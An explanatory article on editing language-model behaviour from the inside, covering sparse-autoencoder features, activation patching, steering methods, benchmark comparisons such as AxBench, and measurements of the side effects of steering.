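# Editing model behaviour through features and small sets of weights, and testing that internal causal structure survives

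## What it means to edit a model from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and calculates how likely each entry in its vocabulary is to come next. Training sets the network's weights, also called parameters, which then stay the same from one text to the next. Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, which the network computes afresh for each text. Developers mostly change a model's behaviour without looking at either, by rewording the prompt or training the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. Editing a model from the inside means picking out a particular pattern of activations or small set of weights, based on some evidence about what it does, and changing it while leaving the rest alone.

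The evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list editing a model's internal mechanisms and parameters as one of the field's practical goals, and say the field is still far from achieving most of them. Part of the difficulty is finding the right mechanisms or parameters to change.

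### Where the computation happens

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, which is just a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

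$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the two terms in the sum are what the two halves of layer $k$ added.

The attention half consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head copies information from one token's residual stream into another's, so a word late in a sentence can depend on an earlier one. The other half, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original size. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts.

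The additions are useful for editing a model because a vector that an experimenter adds by hand at layer 10 passes to later layers exactly as if layer 10 had produced it. Later layers may remove it, though. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads erase what earlier layers wrote by reading it and writing its negative.

### Features and superposition

Single neurons rarely match single concepts, so trying to edit a concept by turning one neuron up or down mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Turning this one down to suppress Korean would also affect citations.

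The usual explanation is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for something recognisable, such as Korean text or a refusal to answer. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps between these directions cause what Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* calls interference, but they do little harm if only a few features are active at any moment. The overlaps are also one reason to expect side effects from an edit, since a push along one direction is also a slight push along every direction that isn't quite perpendicular to it.

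How far this holds in real language models is still open. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks on synthetic data, and its discussion section describes superposition as likely to carry over to larger networks, but the detailed geometry as much less certain to. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. They also caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only place where the model represents refusal. This caution matters more for editing than the geometry does, because an edit to one direction leaves any other representation of the same concept untouched.

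### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, something has to find them. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and produces a long list of feature strengths, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries at zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds everything up, giving a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. In the standard form, which Barez and colleagues trace to Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, training minimises

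$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* used this kind of decomposition to extract more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

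An SAE is trained without labels for its features. Researchers add them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active, and the labels may be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. An SAE therefore gives one workable way to decompose the activations, and a different run might have given another. Since the reconstruction is never exact, replacing $h$ with $\hat{h}$ in a running model also changes the computation a little, even before any edit.

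### Circuits and activation patching

A feature is something the model represents, and a circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a transformer should predict C, which in small two-layer models requires two attention heads. The previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also carries information about the B before it. At the last B, the induction head attends to that position and copies C forward.

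To establish that a component matters, researchers interfere with it. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures what happens to the output. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". Run the model on the second and save the residual stream at, say, layer 10, over the last token of the landmark's name. Then run the first prompt and, at that same place, paste in the saved vector. Everything after that point proceeds normally. The effect of the patch is

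$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

where $M$ could be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If the model now answers "Rome", then the patched vector carried information about the landmark on which the answer depends. If it still answers "Paris", there are two possible readings: that place has nothing to do with the answer, or it does and another route supplies the same information. A single patch can't tell these apart. Interchange interventions use the same kind of swap in a stricter way, by checking the output against what a stated causal model predicts.

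Circuits found this way are seldom complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. The components left out may still handle edge cases or act as a backup.

### Editing activations and editing weights

Edits come in two kinds. The first, usually called steering, changes the model's activations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours. For steering, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. They recorded its activations with and without a behaviour, took the average difference, and added a multiple of it at layer 15 while the model ran, leaving the weights unchanged.

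The second family of methods changes the weights. Some methods compute the change directly. ROME, for instance, rewrites a stored fact by altering a weight matrix. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists potential side effects among the limits of such methods. Other methods find the change through training. Ordinary fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Surgical fine-tuning adjusts a small, deliberately chosen subset of the weights and freezes the rest.

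Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is easy to confuse with surgical fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition to it, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$. Training them takes far fewer computing resources, but the change isn't local, because the product $BA$ generally alters every entry of $W$ and developers often attach these additions throughout the network.

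| Method | What it changes | Reach | Permanence | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Runs that include the prompt | While the prompt stays in the context | Delete the prompt |
| Steering | Activations at chosen layers and tokens | Runs in which the software applies the change | While the intervention is on | Switch it off |
| Surgical fine-tuning or direct weight edit | A small, chosen set of weights | Every input to the edited model | Lasts in that copy of the model | Restore the saved values of those weights |
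| Ordinary fine-tuning | Most or all weights | Every input to the edited model | Lasts in that copy of the model | Restore a full saved copy |
| LoRA adapter | An addition to existing weight matrices | Every input while the adapter is attached | Optional: detachable, or merged into the weights | Detach it, or subtract it if merged |

Weight edits are saved in the model file, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the edits too. The weights alone don't include steering, which the software has to apply each time it runs the model.

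Prompting is hard to beat if the only aim is to get a model to behave a certain way. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that it outperformed steering overall. Steering could match or beat prompting when the target behaviour was as broad as the benchmark allowed, but fell well behind as the target became more specific. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer a partial explanation, which is that a prompt acts strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, and popular steering methods don't reproduce that pattern. When they trained steering models to imitate it, the results beat existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks, so the gap may be due more to crude methods than to steering itself. Steering does offer explicit control over the intervention. As *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out, the experimenter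 chooses the direction, strength, layer and token position. She therefore knows exactly what she changed, which is hard to know when she rewords a prompt.

### The same answers by different means

Software engineers routinely use regression tests, which are fixed checks that something which worked before still works after a change. Suppose a programmer maintains a function that turns "3 March 2024" into "2024-03-03". She writes down a few dozen inputs with their correct outputs, including awkward ones such as 29 February, and has the computer check them all after every change to the code. If a colleague later speeds up the function but breaks its handling of leap years, the test fails the same day, before a customer runs into the error. A pass shows only that the function still handles the listed cases correctly.

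Such tests normally check only the function's outputs, so that the colleague is free to rewrite how it computes them. The natural counterpart for a language model is to run the same benchmark before and after an edit and compare the scores. But a date parser has a narrow job and code that a programmer can read, and a language model has neither. It will receive inputs far more varied than those in any benchmark, and two models can reach the same answer to every benchmark question in different ways.

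In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules gave identical answers on the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept (()()) and reject (()((. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

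Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an impossible order. One cluster of models accepted nearly all of these strings and another rejected most of them. Among models with two or three layers, the random starting point helped determine which rule a model followed. A third, smaller cluster used the first symbol alone, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. These models can't have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, or they would have failed the original test. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut comes from a circuit left over from early in training, which the models had learned to suppress only on familiar inputs.

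Li and colleagues trained these models separately rather than editing one into another, and bracket strings are very different from language. Still, if an edit switched a model from tracking nesting to counting brackets, its score on the original test would not change.

Looking inside the models partly solved this problem. Some attention heads tracked the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But when the researchers switched off heads of this kind, they found that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule, not supporting it. The effect of switching off a head on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with the effect on new ones. Checking a model's internals only on familiar inputs therefore has the same weakness as checking its answers only on those inputs.

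## How steering a single feature works

Steering with one feature takes four choices: the layer at which to intervene, the feature, the strength of the change, and the tokens to apply it to. The software makes the change while the model runs, and later layers compute from the changed activations. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the feature is harder, and much of the disagreement over whether SAE features are useful for steering comes from how researchers choose it.

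### Adding, clamping and ablating

Take the residual stream vector $h$ at one token, and let $d$ be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. For an SAE feature, $d$ comes from the decoder. Let $a$ be the feature's current activation at that token. The simplest operation adds a fixed amount $\alpha$ of the direction, whatever $a$ happens to be:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Clamping sets the feature to a target value $t$, so the size of the push depends on how active the feature already is:

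$$h' = h + (t - a)d$$

Ablation removes whatever component $h$ has along $d$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)d$$

Suppose $h = (2, 1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The current activation is $h \cdot d = 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.6$.

| Operation | Calculation | Result | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $5d$ | (2, 1, 0) + (0, 3, 4) | (2, 4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Clamp to 5 | (2, 1, 0) + 4.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (2, 3.64, 3.52) | 5 |
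| Ablate | (2, 1, 0) − 0.6 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0.64, −0.48) | 0 |

The first number stays at 2 because $d$ has a zero there. Adding and clamping give similar results only because the feature was nearly inactive to begin with. At a token where its activation was already 7, adding $5d$ would raise it to 12, while clamping would lower it to 5.

The example also uses $h \cdot d$ as the activation, which isn't quite accurate for an SAE. The encoder has its own weights and usually a threshold, so a feature's activation may be zero at a token where $h \cdot d$ is 0.6. Researchers call both clamping the feature to zero and applying the ablation formula "ablation", but in this case clamping would change nothing, while the formula would still remove $0.6d$.

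### What happens to the reconstruction error

Addition uses only the direction $d$, so it doesn't require running the SAE and introduces no reconstruction error. Clamping, however, requires the encoder to calculate $a$. One must also decide what to pass to the next layer, because the decoder's output only approximates $h$.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) first compute the SAE's reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat{h}$, where $h$ is the model's activation and $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. They then set the chosen feature to its target value, decode, and add $e$ back. Because the decoder is a weighted sum of feature directions, the result is exactly $h + (t - a)d$, where $a$ is the feature's original value, $t$ is its target and $d$ is its decoder direction. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) don't add the error back, so the model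 continues from the decoder's output. Suppose the SAE reconstructs (2, 1, 0) as (1.8, 1, 0.1), and the feature's direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Raising the feature by 5 then gives (1.8, 4, 4.1) without the error and (2, 4, 4) with it. If text steered without the error is worse, this may be partly due to the SAE's reconstruction error rather than the feature.

### Strength and token positions

A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the residual-stream vectors being steered. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average length of these vectors at the layers they steered in three open models. It was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A strength of 10 is therefore less than 1% of the average length in the Qwen model, but nearly 30% in the Llama model.

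Even with a sensible scale, finding the right strength is mostly trial and error. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths for every concept in *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of controlling language models. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following its instructions. In later layers, the concept became steadily more prominent as strength increased, but in earlier layers it peaked and then faded. Anthropic had earlier described a "sweet spot" of strengths, beyond which steering can leave a model unusable.

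Researchers also differ on which tokens to steer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer every token, including those in the prompt, as do Jørgensen and Hansen. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) starts at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. Steering the whole prompt changes what later tokens can copy from it through attention, so the two approaches can be rather different interventions even with the same feature and strength.

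### A label describes when a feature is active

A feature's label describes when the feature is active. An experimenter who picks a feature by its label, which is the obvious method, has to hope that the feature also causes what the label describes.

Wu and colleagues have some of the clearest evidence that a feature can detect a concept well without steering well. For each of 500 concepts, they steered first with the SAE feature whose published label described the concept, then with the feature that best separated texts containing the concept from texts without it. The second set of features detected the concepts far better, with an average score of 0.917 against 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They steered no better, averaging 0.157 against 0.165 on a scale that runs to 2.

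Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. If the feature caused disclaimers, amplifying it should have produced more of them, but both amplifying and suppressing it produced fewer. The share of answers containing a disclaimer fell from 87.5% without steering to 34.4% at +500 and 0% at +1,000. With suppression, it fell to 72.9% at −500 and 3.1% at −1,000.

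At +500 the model often replaced the disclaimer with musings on the nature of thought, but only 12 of the 96 steered answers met the researchers' standard for varied, unrepetitive wording, compared with 89 of the unsteered ones. Suppressing a feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B left the wording as varied as in normal text. It cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label, but it also made the model speak as a collective "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%.

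### Steering grids

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen propose testing several strengths instead. At each strength, they would steer separately with the single feature, several features together, and random directions that distort the residual stream by the same amount.

Reading along a row helps to separate a change in behaviour from a breakdown. For the feature labelled "humans creating art", the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose with the steering value, from 0% at −1,000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500, roughly as one would expect. For another feature, "metaphysical questions", 88.9% of the outputs at +1,000 were loops or word salad, so the near absence of philosophical vocabulary there reflects a breakdown rather than a reversal of the feature's effect.

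Suppressing several features together can reveal a role that suppressing each one alone does not. The researchers took three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder, and suppressed them one at a time at −500. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. With all three suppressed at once, 7 of 72 answers kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. This happened in only 6 of 2,400 answers under random directions that distorted the residual stream about equally, and in none of 360 when the researchers suppressed other sets of three features with the same combined size. A feature may therefore look dispensable only because other features compensate for its loss, much as patching a single activation can miss a component that has a backup.

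The sample is small, with seven answers and only six prompts. The researchers also screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features for other clean switches from one manner of speaking to another and found none. They think this is because the model's text had already deteriorated at the strengths where a switch would show. These experiments establish that labels can mislead in this way, but they don't measure how often it happens.

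### Choosing features by their effect on the output

If labels are unreliable, one alternative is to steer briefly with each candidate and look at the result. Arad and colleagues turn this into a score. They first multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to convert its final residual stream into scores for each vocabulary entry, a technique called the logit lens. This gives 20 tokens that the feature should promote most if no later layer interfered. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and find the best-ranked of those 20 tokens among the model's predictions. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ entries, they calculate

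$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Computing the score requires no examples of the concept. It takes only one run of the model per feature, because $P$ without steering is negligible on a neutral prompt.

They also define a feature's input score as the share of its most activating tokens that also appear in its list of 20. In the first half of Gemma 2's layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and few features scored highly on both. One early feature was very active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a later feature for "hair", with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, produced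 a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

This suggests taking features from later layers, but the output score also helps in choosing among those features. Across later-layer features, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of about 0.8 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of this agreement is expected, because the output score and this measure of success use the same list of 20 tokens. A separate judge that rates whole answers is a better test, and Arad and colleagues ran one on AxBench, described below.

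### Choosing features by correlation with success

The output score suits topics, which have characteristic words, but answering exam questions correctly has no such words. Cho and colleagues instead let the model answer a set of questions, record how active each SAE feature is on the tokens it generates, and correlate this with whether the answers are right. They then steer by adding the directions of the features with the highest positive correlation. They set each feature's strength to its average activation during correct answers, which avoids a search.

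Choosing features by correlation alone could easily pick one that accompanies right answers without causing them. One variant of CorrSteer therefore tests each selected feature on separate questions and keeps only those that raise the score. The other two variants don't have this filter. One uses the best feature in the whole model, and the other uses the best feature from each layer.

Steering a single feature in Gemma-2-2B had little effect. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 52.2% to 53.0%, and the score on HarmBench, which measures refusals of harmful requests, stayed at 46.6%. Steering one feature per layer raised these scores to 55.5% and 73.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 55.8% on MMLU. But steering one feature per layer also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 54.4% to an average of 40.3%, and results varied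 enormously between runs. Testing the features first mostly prevented that drop, leaving accuracy at 53.1%.

Some of the MMLU gain may come from the format of the answers rather than their content. Cho and colleagues report that the features selected for multiple-choice tasks largely concern structured output. They also let the model answer freely on MMLU-Pro, a harder test in the same format. Features chosen on MMLU raised accuracy there from 14.0% to 19.7%, while features chosen on MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 17.6%. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, steering made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that their method amplifies what the model already does and doesn't add knowledge.

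Choosing the features at the top of a statistical ranking also seems to be suboptimal. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports this across several steering methods and tasks. SAEs often split one concept over several similar features, and the top of a ranking may include only some of them. The paper compares features with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the behaviour from the model's activations. Features whose directions were close to the probe's tended to steer about equally well, which is a reason to include near neighbours of the top-ranked ones.

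Selecting by causal effect doesn't always work better either. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads, rather than SAE features, in two ways: by how much patching each one made a desired response more likely, and by probes. When they steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards refusing by adding an average difference in activations, success averaged 0.46 with the causal ranking and 0.20 with probes. In OLMo-13B, probes did slightly better on the same task, with 0.58 against 0.55. The causal ranking did better more often than not across their tasks and models.

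### The AxBench result

In January 2025, AxBench put SAE steering next to the alternatives on a larger scale than earlier benchmarks had. Wu and colleagues asked two sizes of Gemma 2 to carry out ordinary instructions while working in an unrelated concept. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

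$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen later used the same scoring. When they steered a model with an "alcohol" feature and asked for the French for "good evening", it answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response scored 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. When they steered with a "China" feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing, which scored zero.

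The table shows average scores for the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, at the two layers that Wu and colleagues tested. The last two rows come from the later repeat by Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
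| SAE feature, repeat, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, repeat, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Difference in means is the simple steering vector described earlier. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction on labelled examples to both detect and produce a concept. Prompting outperformed every other method on this model, and SAE features did worse than even the simple vector. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE features' poor result at least partly to their automatically generated labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

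In Arad and colleagues' table, filtering out features raised scores to about 1.9 times their own unfiltered scores at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. This is less than the two- to threefold improvement they attribute to choosing the right features. Their repeat of the original experiment scored higher than the original even before they filtered out any features, and this difference accounts for about three quarters of the total gain at layer 31. They suggest it may have arisen because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable.

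The filtered average also isn't directly comparable with the scores for LoRA and the other methods. Each concept in the benchmark has one SAE feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept. The other methods' scores still include all the concepts, easy and hard.

### The 2026 reply

In a reply that appeared in May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. For each SAE feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they clamped each feature at a range of strengths, adding the reconstruction error back, and scored the answers as in AxBench.

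For several forums, the steering scores at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B were about level with AxBench's LoRA result (around 0.6) and well above difference in means. The subtitle's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines therefore holds for difference in means, but prompting still scored higher. The researchers didn't use layer 17 to develop the method, so the result isn't just an effect of tuning. However, they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

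The comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and didn't train LoRA on their own concepts, which are plain tags such as "baseball". Their prompting scores rose too, which they think may be because the model understands simpler labels better. They argue that simpler labels don't explain everything, because when they looked only at how well the concept appeared in the answers, features with the new labels had mostly caught up with prompting and features with the old labels had not. This is good evidence that the new labels describe what the features do. They also present tuning the strength separately for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe tuning it for each concept too, so this can't explain much of the difference.

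More surprisingly, dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. Features chosen only for how well their activity matched a tag steered well, which seems to contradict AxBench's finding that better detectors don't steer better. The most likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching pairs of feature and tag and didn't have to steer towards the other tags. Arad and colleagues' filter has a similar effect. Both papers give decent evidence that some SAE features steer well and can be identified. A developer who needs one particular behaviour is in a situation more like that of Wu and colleagues, because the dictionary may not contain a good feature for it.

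Work on simple steering vectors has also continued. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (October 2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from 1,000 synthetic stories for each side of a pair. Using a judge adapted from AxBench, they measured a best average steering score of 1.18 on Gemma-2-9B and slightly higher scores on a Qwen and a Llama model of similar size. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because each prompt already concerned the vector's theme, which presumably makes steering easier.

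Their measurements suggest one reason why the same kind of vector did badly in AxBench. Two vectors for the same concept, each built from only 8 stories per side, had a cosine similarity of just 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means identical directions. With 128 stories per side, the similarity was above 0.9. Wu and colleagues used 72 examples per side, so their vectors may have been somewhat noisy. A fair comparison of SAE features and simple vectors would need to test both on the same concepts and prompts, with the same judge and enough stories to make the vectors stable.

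## What else changes when a feature is steered

AxBench's scores for fluency and following instructions reflect some of the damage that steering does, but only in the answer being judged. The same steering may also have collateral effects, which are changes outside the target, such as in how the model handles a different topic, a maths problem or a dangerous request. Researchers look for these effects in the activations of other features and in the model's behaviour on other tasks.

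### Why one push moves other features

Let $h$ be the residual stream at the steered layer, and let $\phi_j(h)$ be the activation of some feature $j$ in a later layer. It depends on $h$ through everything the model computes in between. Adding $\alpha d$ to $h$ changes it by

$$\Delta u_j = \phi_j(h + \alpha d) - \phi_j(h) \approx \alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ gives the rate at which feature $j$'s activation changes as each entry of $h$ increases. Suppose we steer along the direction used earlier, $d = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, with a strength of 5. If the later feature's gradient is (0.3, 0.5, −0.25), the dot product is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so its activation rises by about 0.5. If the gradient is (0.9, 0.8, −0.6), the two contributions cancel and the activation does not change. They cancel only when the gradient is exactly perpendicular to $d$, which superposition makes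 unlikely.

The experimenter wants some of these changes in other features. If amplifying a feature for rain makes a later feature for umbrellas more active, that is probably part of how the steering works. The formula gives the size of each change but doesn't show which changes are useful.

The gradient also depends on $h$, so the same push can have different effects in different texts. The approximation holds only for small pushes. If a later feature is below its activation threshold, its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no change, but a big enough push could switch the feature on.

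Categories of behaviour can overlap in the same way as single features. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports that different behaviours share parts of the activation space, so steering one category can affect another. The paper gives this as a reason why targeted interventions often change behaviours they weren't meant to change.

### Effect stability and collateral spread

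Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, turns these ideas into two measurements. Effect stability is how consistently a feature pushes the model's output in the same direction across different texts. For each text $i$, let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change that steering causes in the model's scores for all vocabulary entries, and let $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ be the average of these changes over $n$ texts. The stability is

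$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\left(\Delta\ell_i, \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)$$

A signed stability of 1 means that steering changes the scores in the same direction every time. Absolute stability ignores the sign of each cosine. Suppose steering has the effect (1, 0) in three texts and (−1, 0) in a fourth. The average effect is (0.5, 0), and the cosines with it are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The signed stability is therefore 0.5, while the absolute stability is 1 because all four effects lie on one line.

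Collateral spread is how widely the push disturbs other features. Duan takes a fixed panel of frequently active features from a later layer and counts how many of them change by more than 0.05, averaged over the texts. Call this count $C$. A feature that has a large effect on the output will usually disturb more of the panel too, so the main measure divides by the average size of that effect, $E$:

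$$\tilde{C} = \frac{C}{E + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. A feature that moves 40 others with an effect of size 10 scores about 4, and so does one that moves 20 others with an effect of size 5.

The count includes changes that help produce the intended behaviour, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean fewer unwanted effects. The count also doesn't measure behaviour directly, since the panel consists of SAE features and a user sees only text.

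### Predicting which features steer cleanly

Measuring these quantities requires steering with a feature across many texts. Duan asked whether statistics computed without steering, which take less compute, could predict them. Duan tested 300 features in each of four combinations of model and SAE, covering three types of SAE. For each feature, Duan added its direction with a strength of 1 at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. The feature was very active on some passages and barely active or inactive on others.

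The statistics described each feature's geometry, how often it was active, which other features were active alongside it, and its direct effect on the vocabulary scores, as in the logit lens. One geometric statistic, crowding, is the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. A regression combined the statistics to predict the results for features that were not used to fit it. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, where 1 means the predicted order was exactly right and 0 means it was no better than chance.

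| Model | Signed stability | Collateral count | Best single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding (0.47 with collateral) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on vocabulary scores (0.39 with collateral) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the feature's encoder vector (0.35 with stability) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on vocabulary scores (0.46 with collateral) |

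These regressions left out how strongly each feature is normally active, to check that they weren't just picking out strong features. They did much better than a prediction based on how often a feature is active, by an average of 0.19 in Gemma and 0.39 to 0.45 in the other three. But the best single predictor varied, so the results don't support a general rule such as "avoid crowded features". In Gemma, nothing predicted the absolute version of stability.

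The correlations for collateral need some caution because they use the raw count, which isn't divided by the size of the effect. A feature whose direction has a large effect on the vocabulary scores may disturb more features simply because steering it changes the model more. When Duan controlled for effect size in the stability results, most of the signal remained, except in Gemma. Duan reports no such check for the collateral count.

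A second experiment is more convincing on this point. Duan trained the regression on some of the features, ranked the others, and steered with the 25 to 32 features at each end of the ranking on new texts. In Llama, the features predicted to be cleanest disturbed 0.209 other features per unit of effect, against 0.281 for those predicted to be messiest, about a quarter fewer. The two groups had effects of almost the same size and did not differ in stability. In GPT-2, the clean group did better on both measures, with an absolute stability of 0.610 against 0.538, though the difference in collateral disturbance was not significant under the strictest statistical correction. In Pythia, the clean group did better only on stability. In Gemma, its collateral disturbance was only 4% lower, and it was, if anything, slightly less stable.

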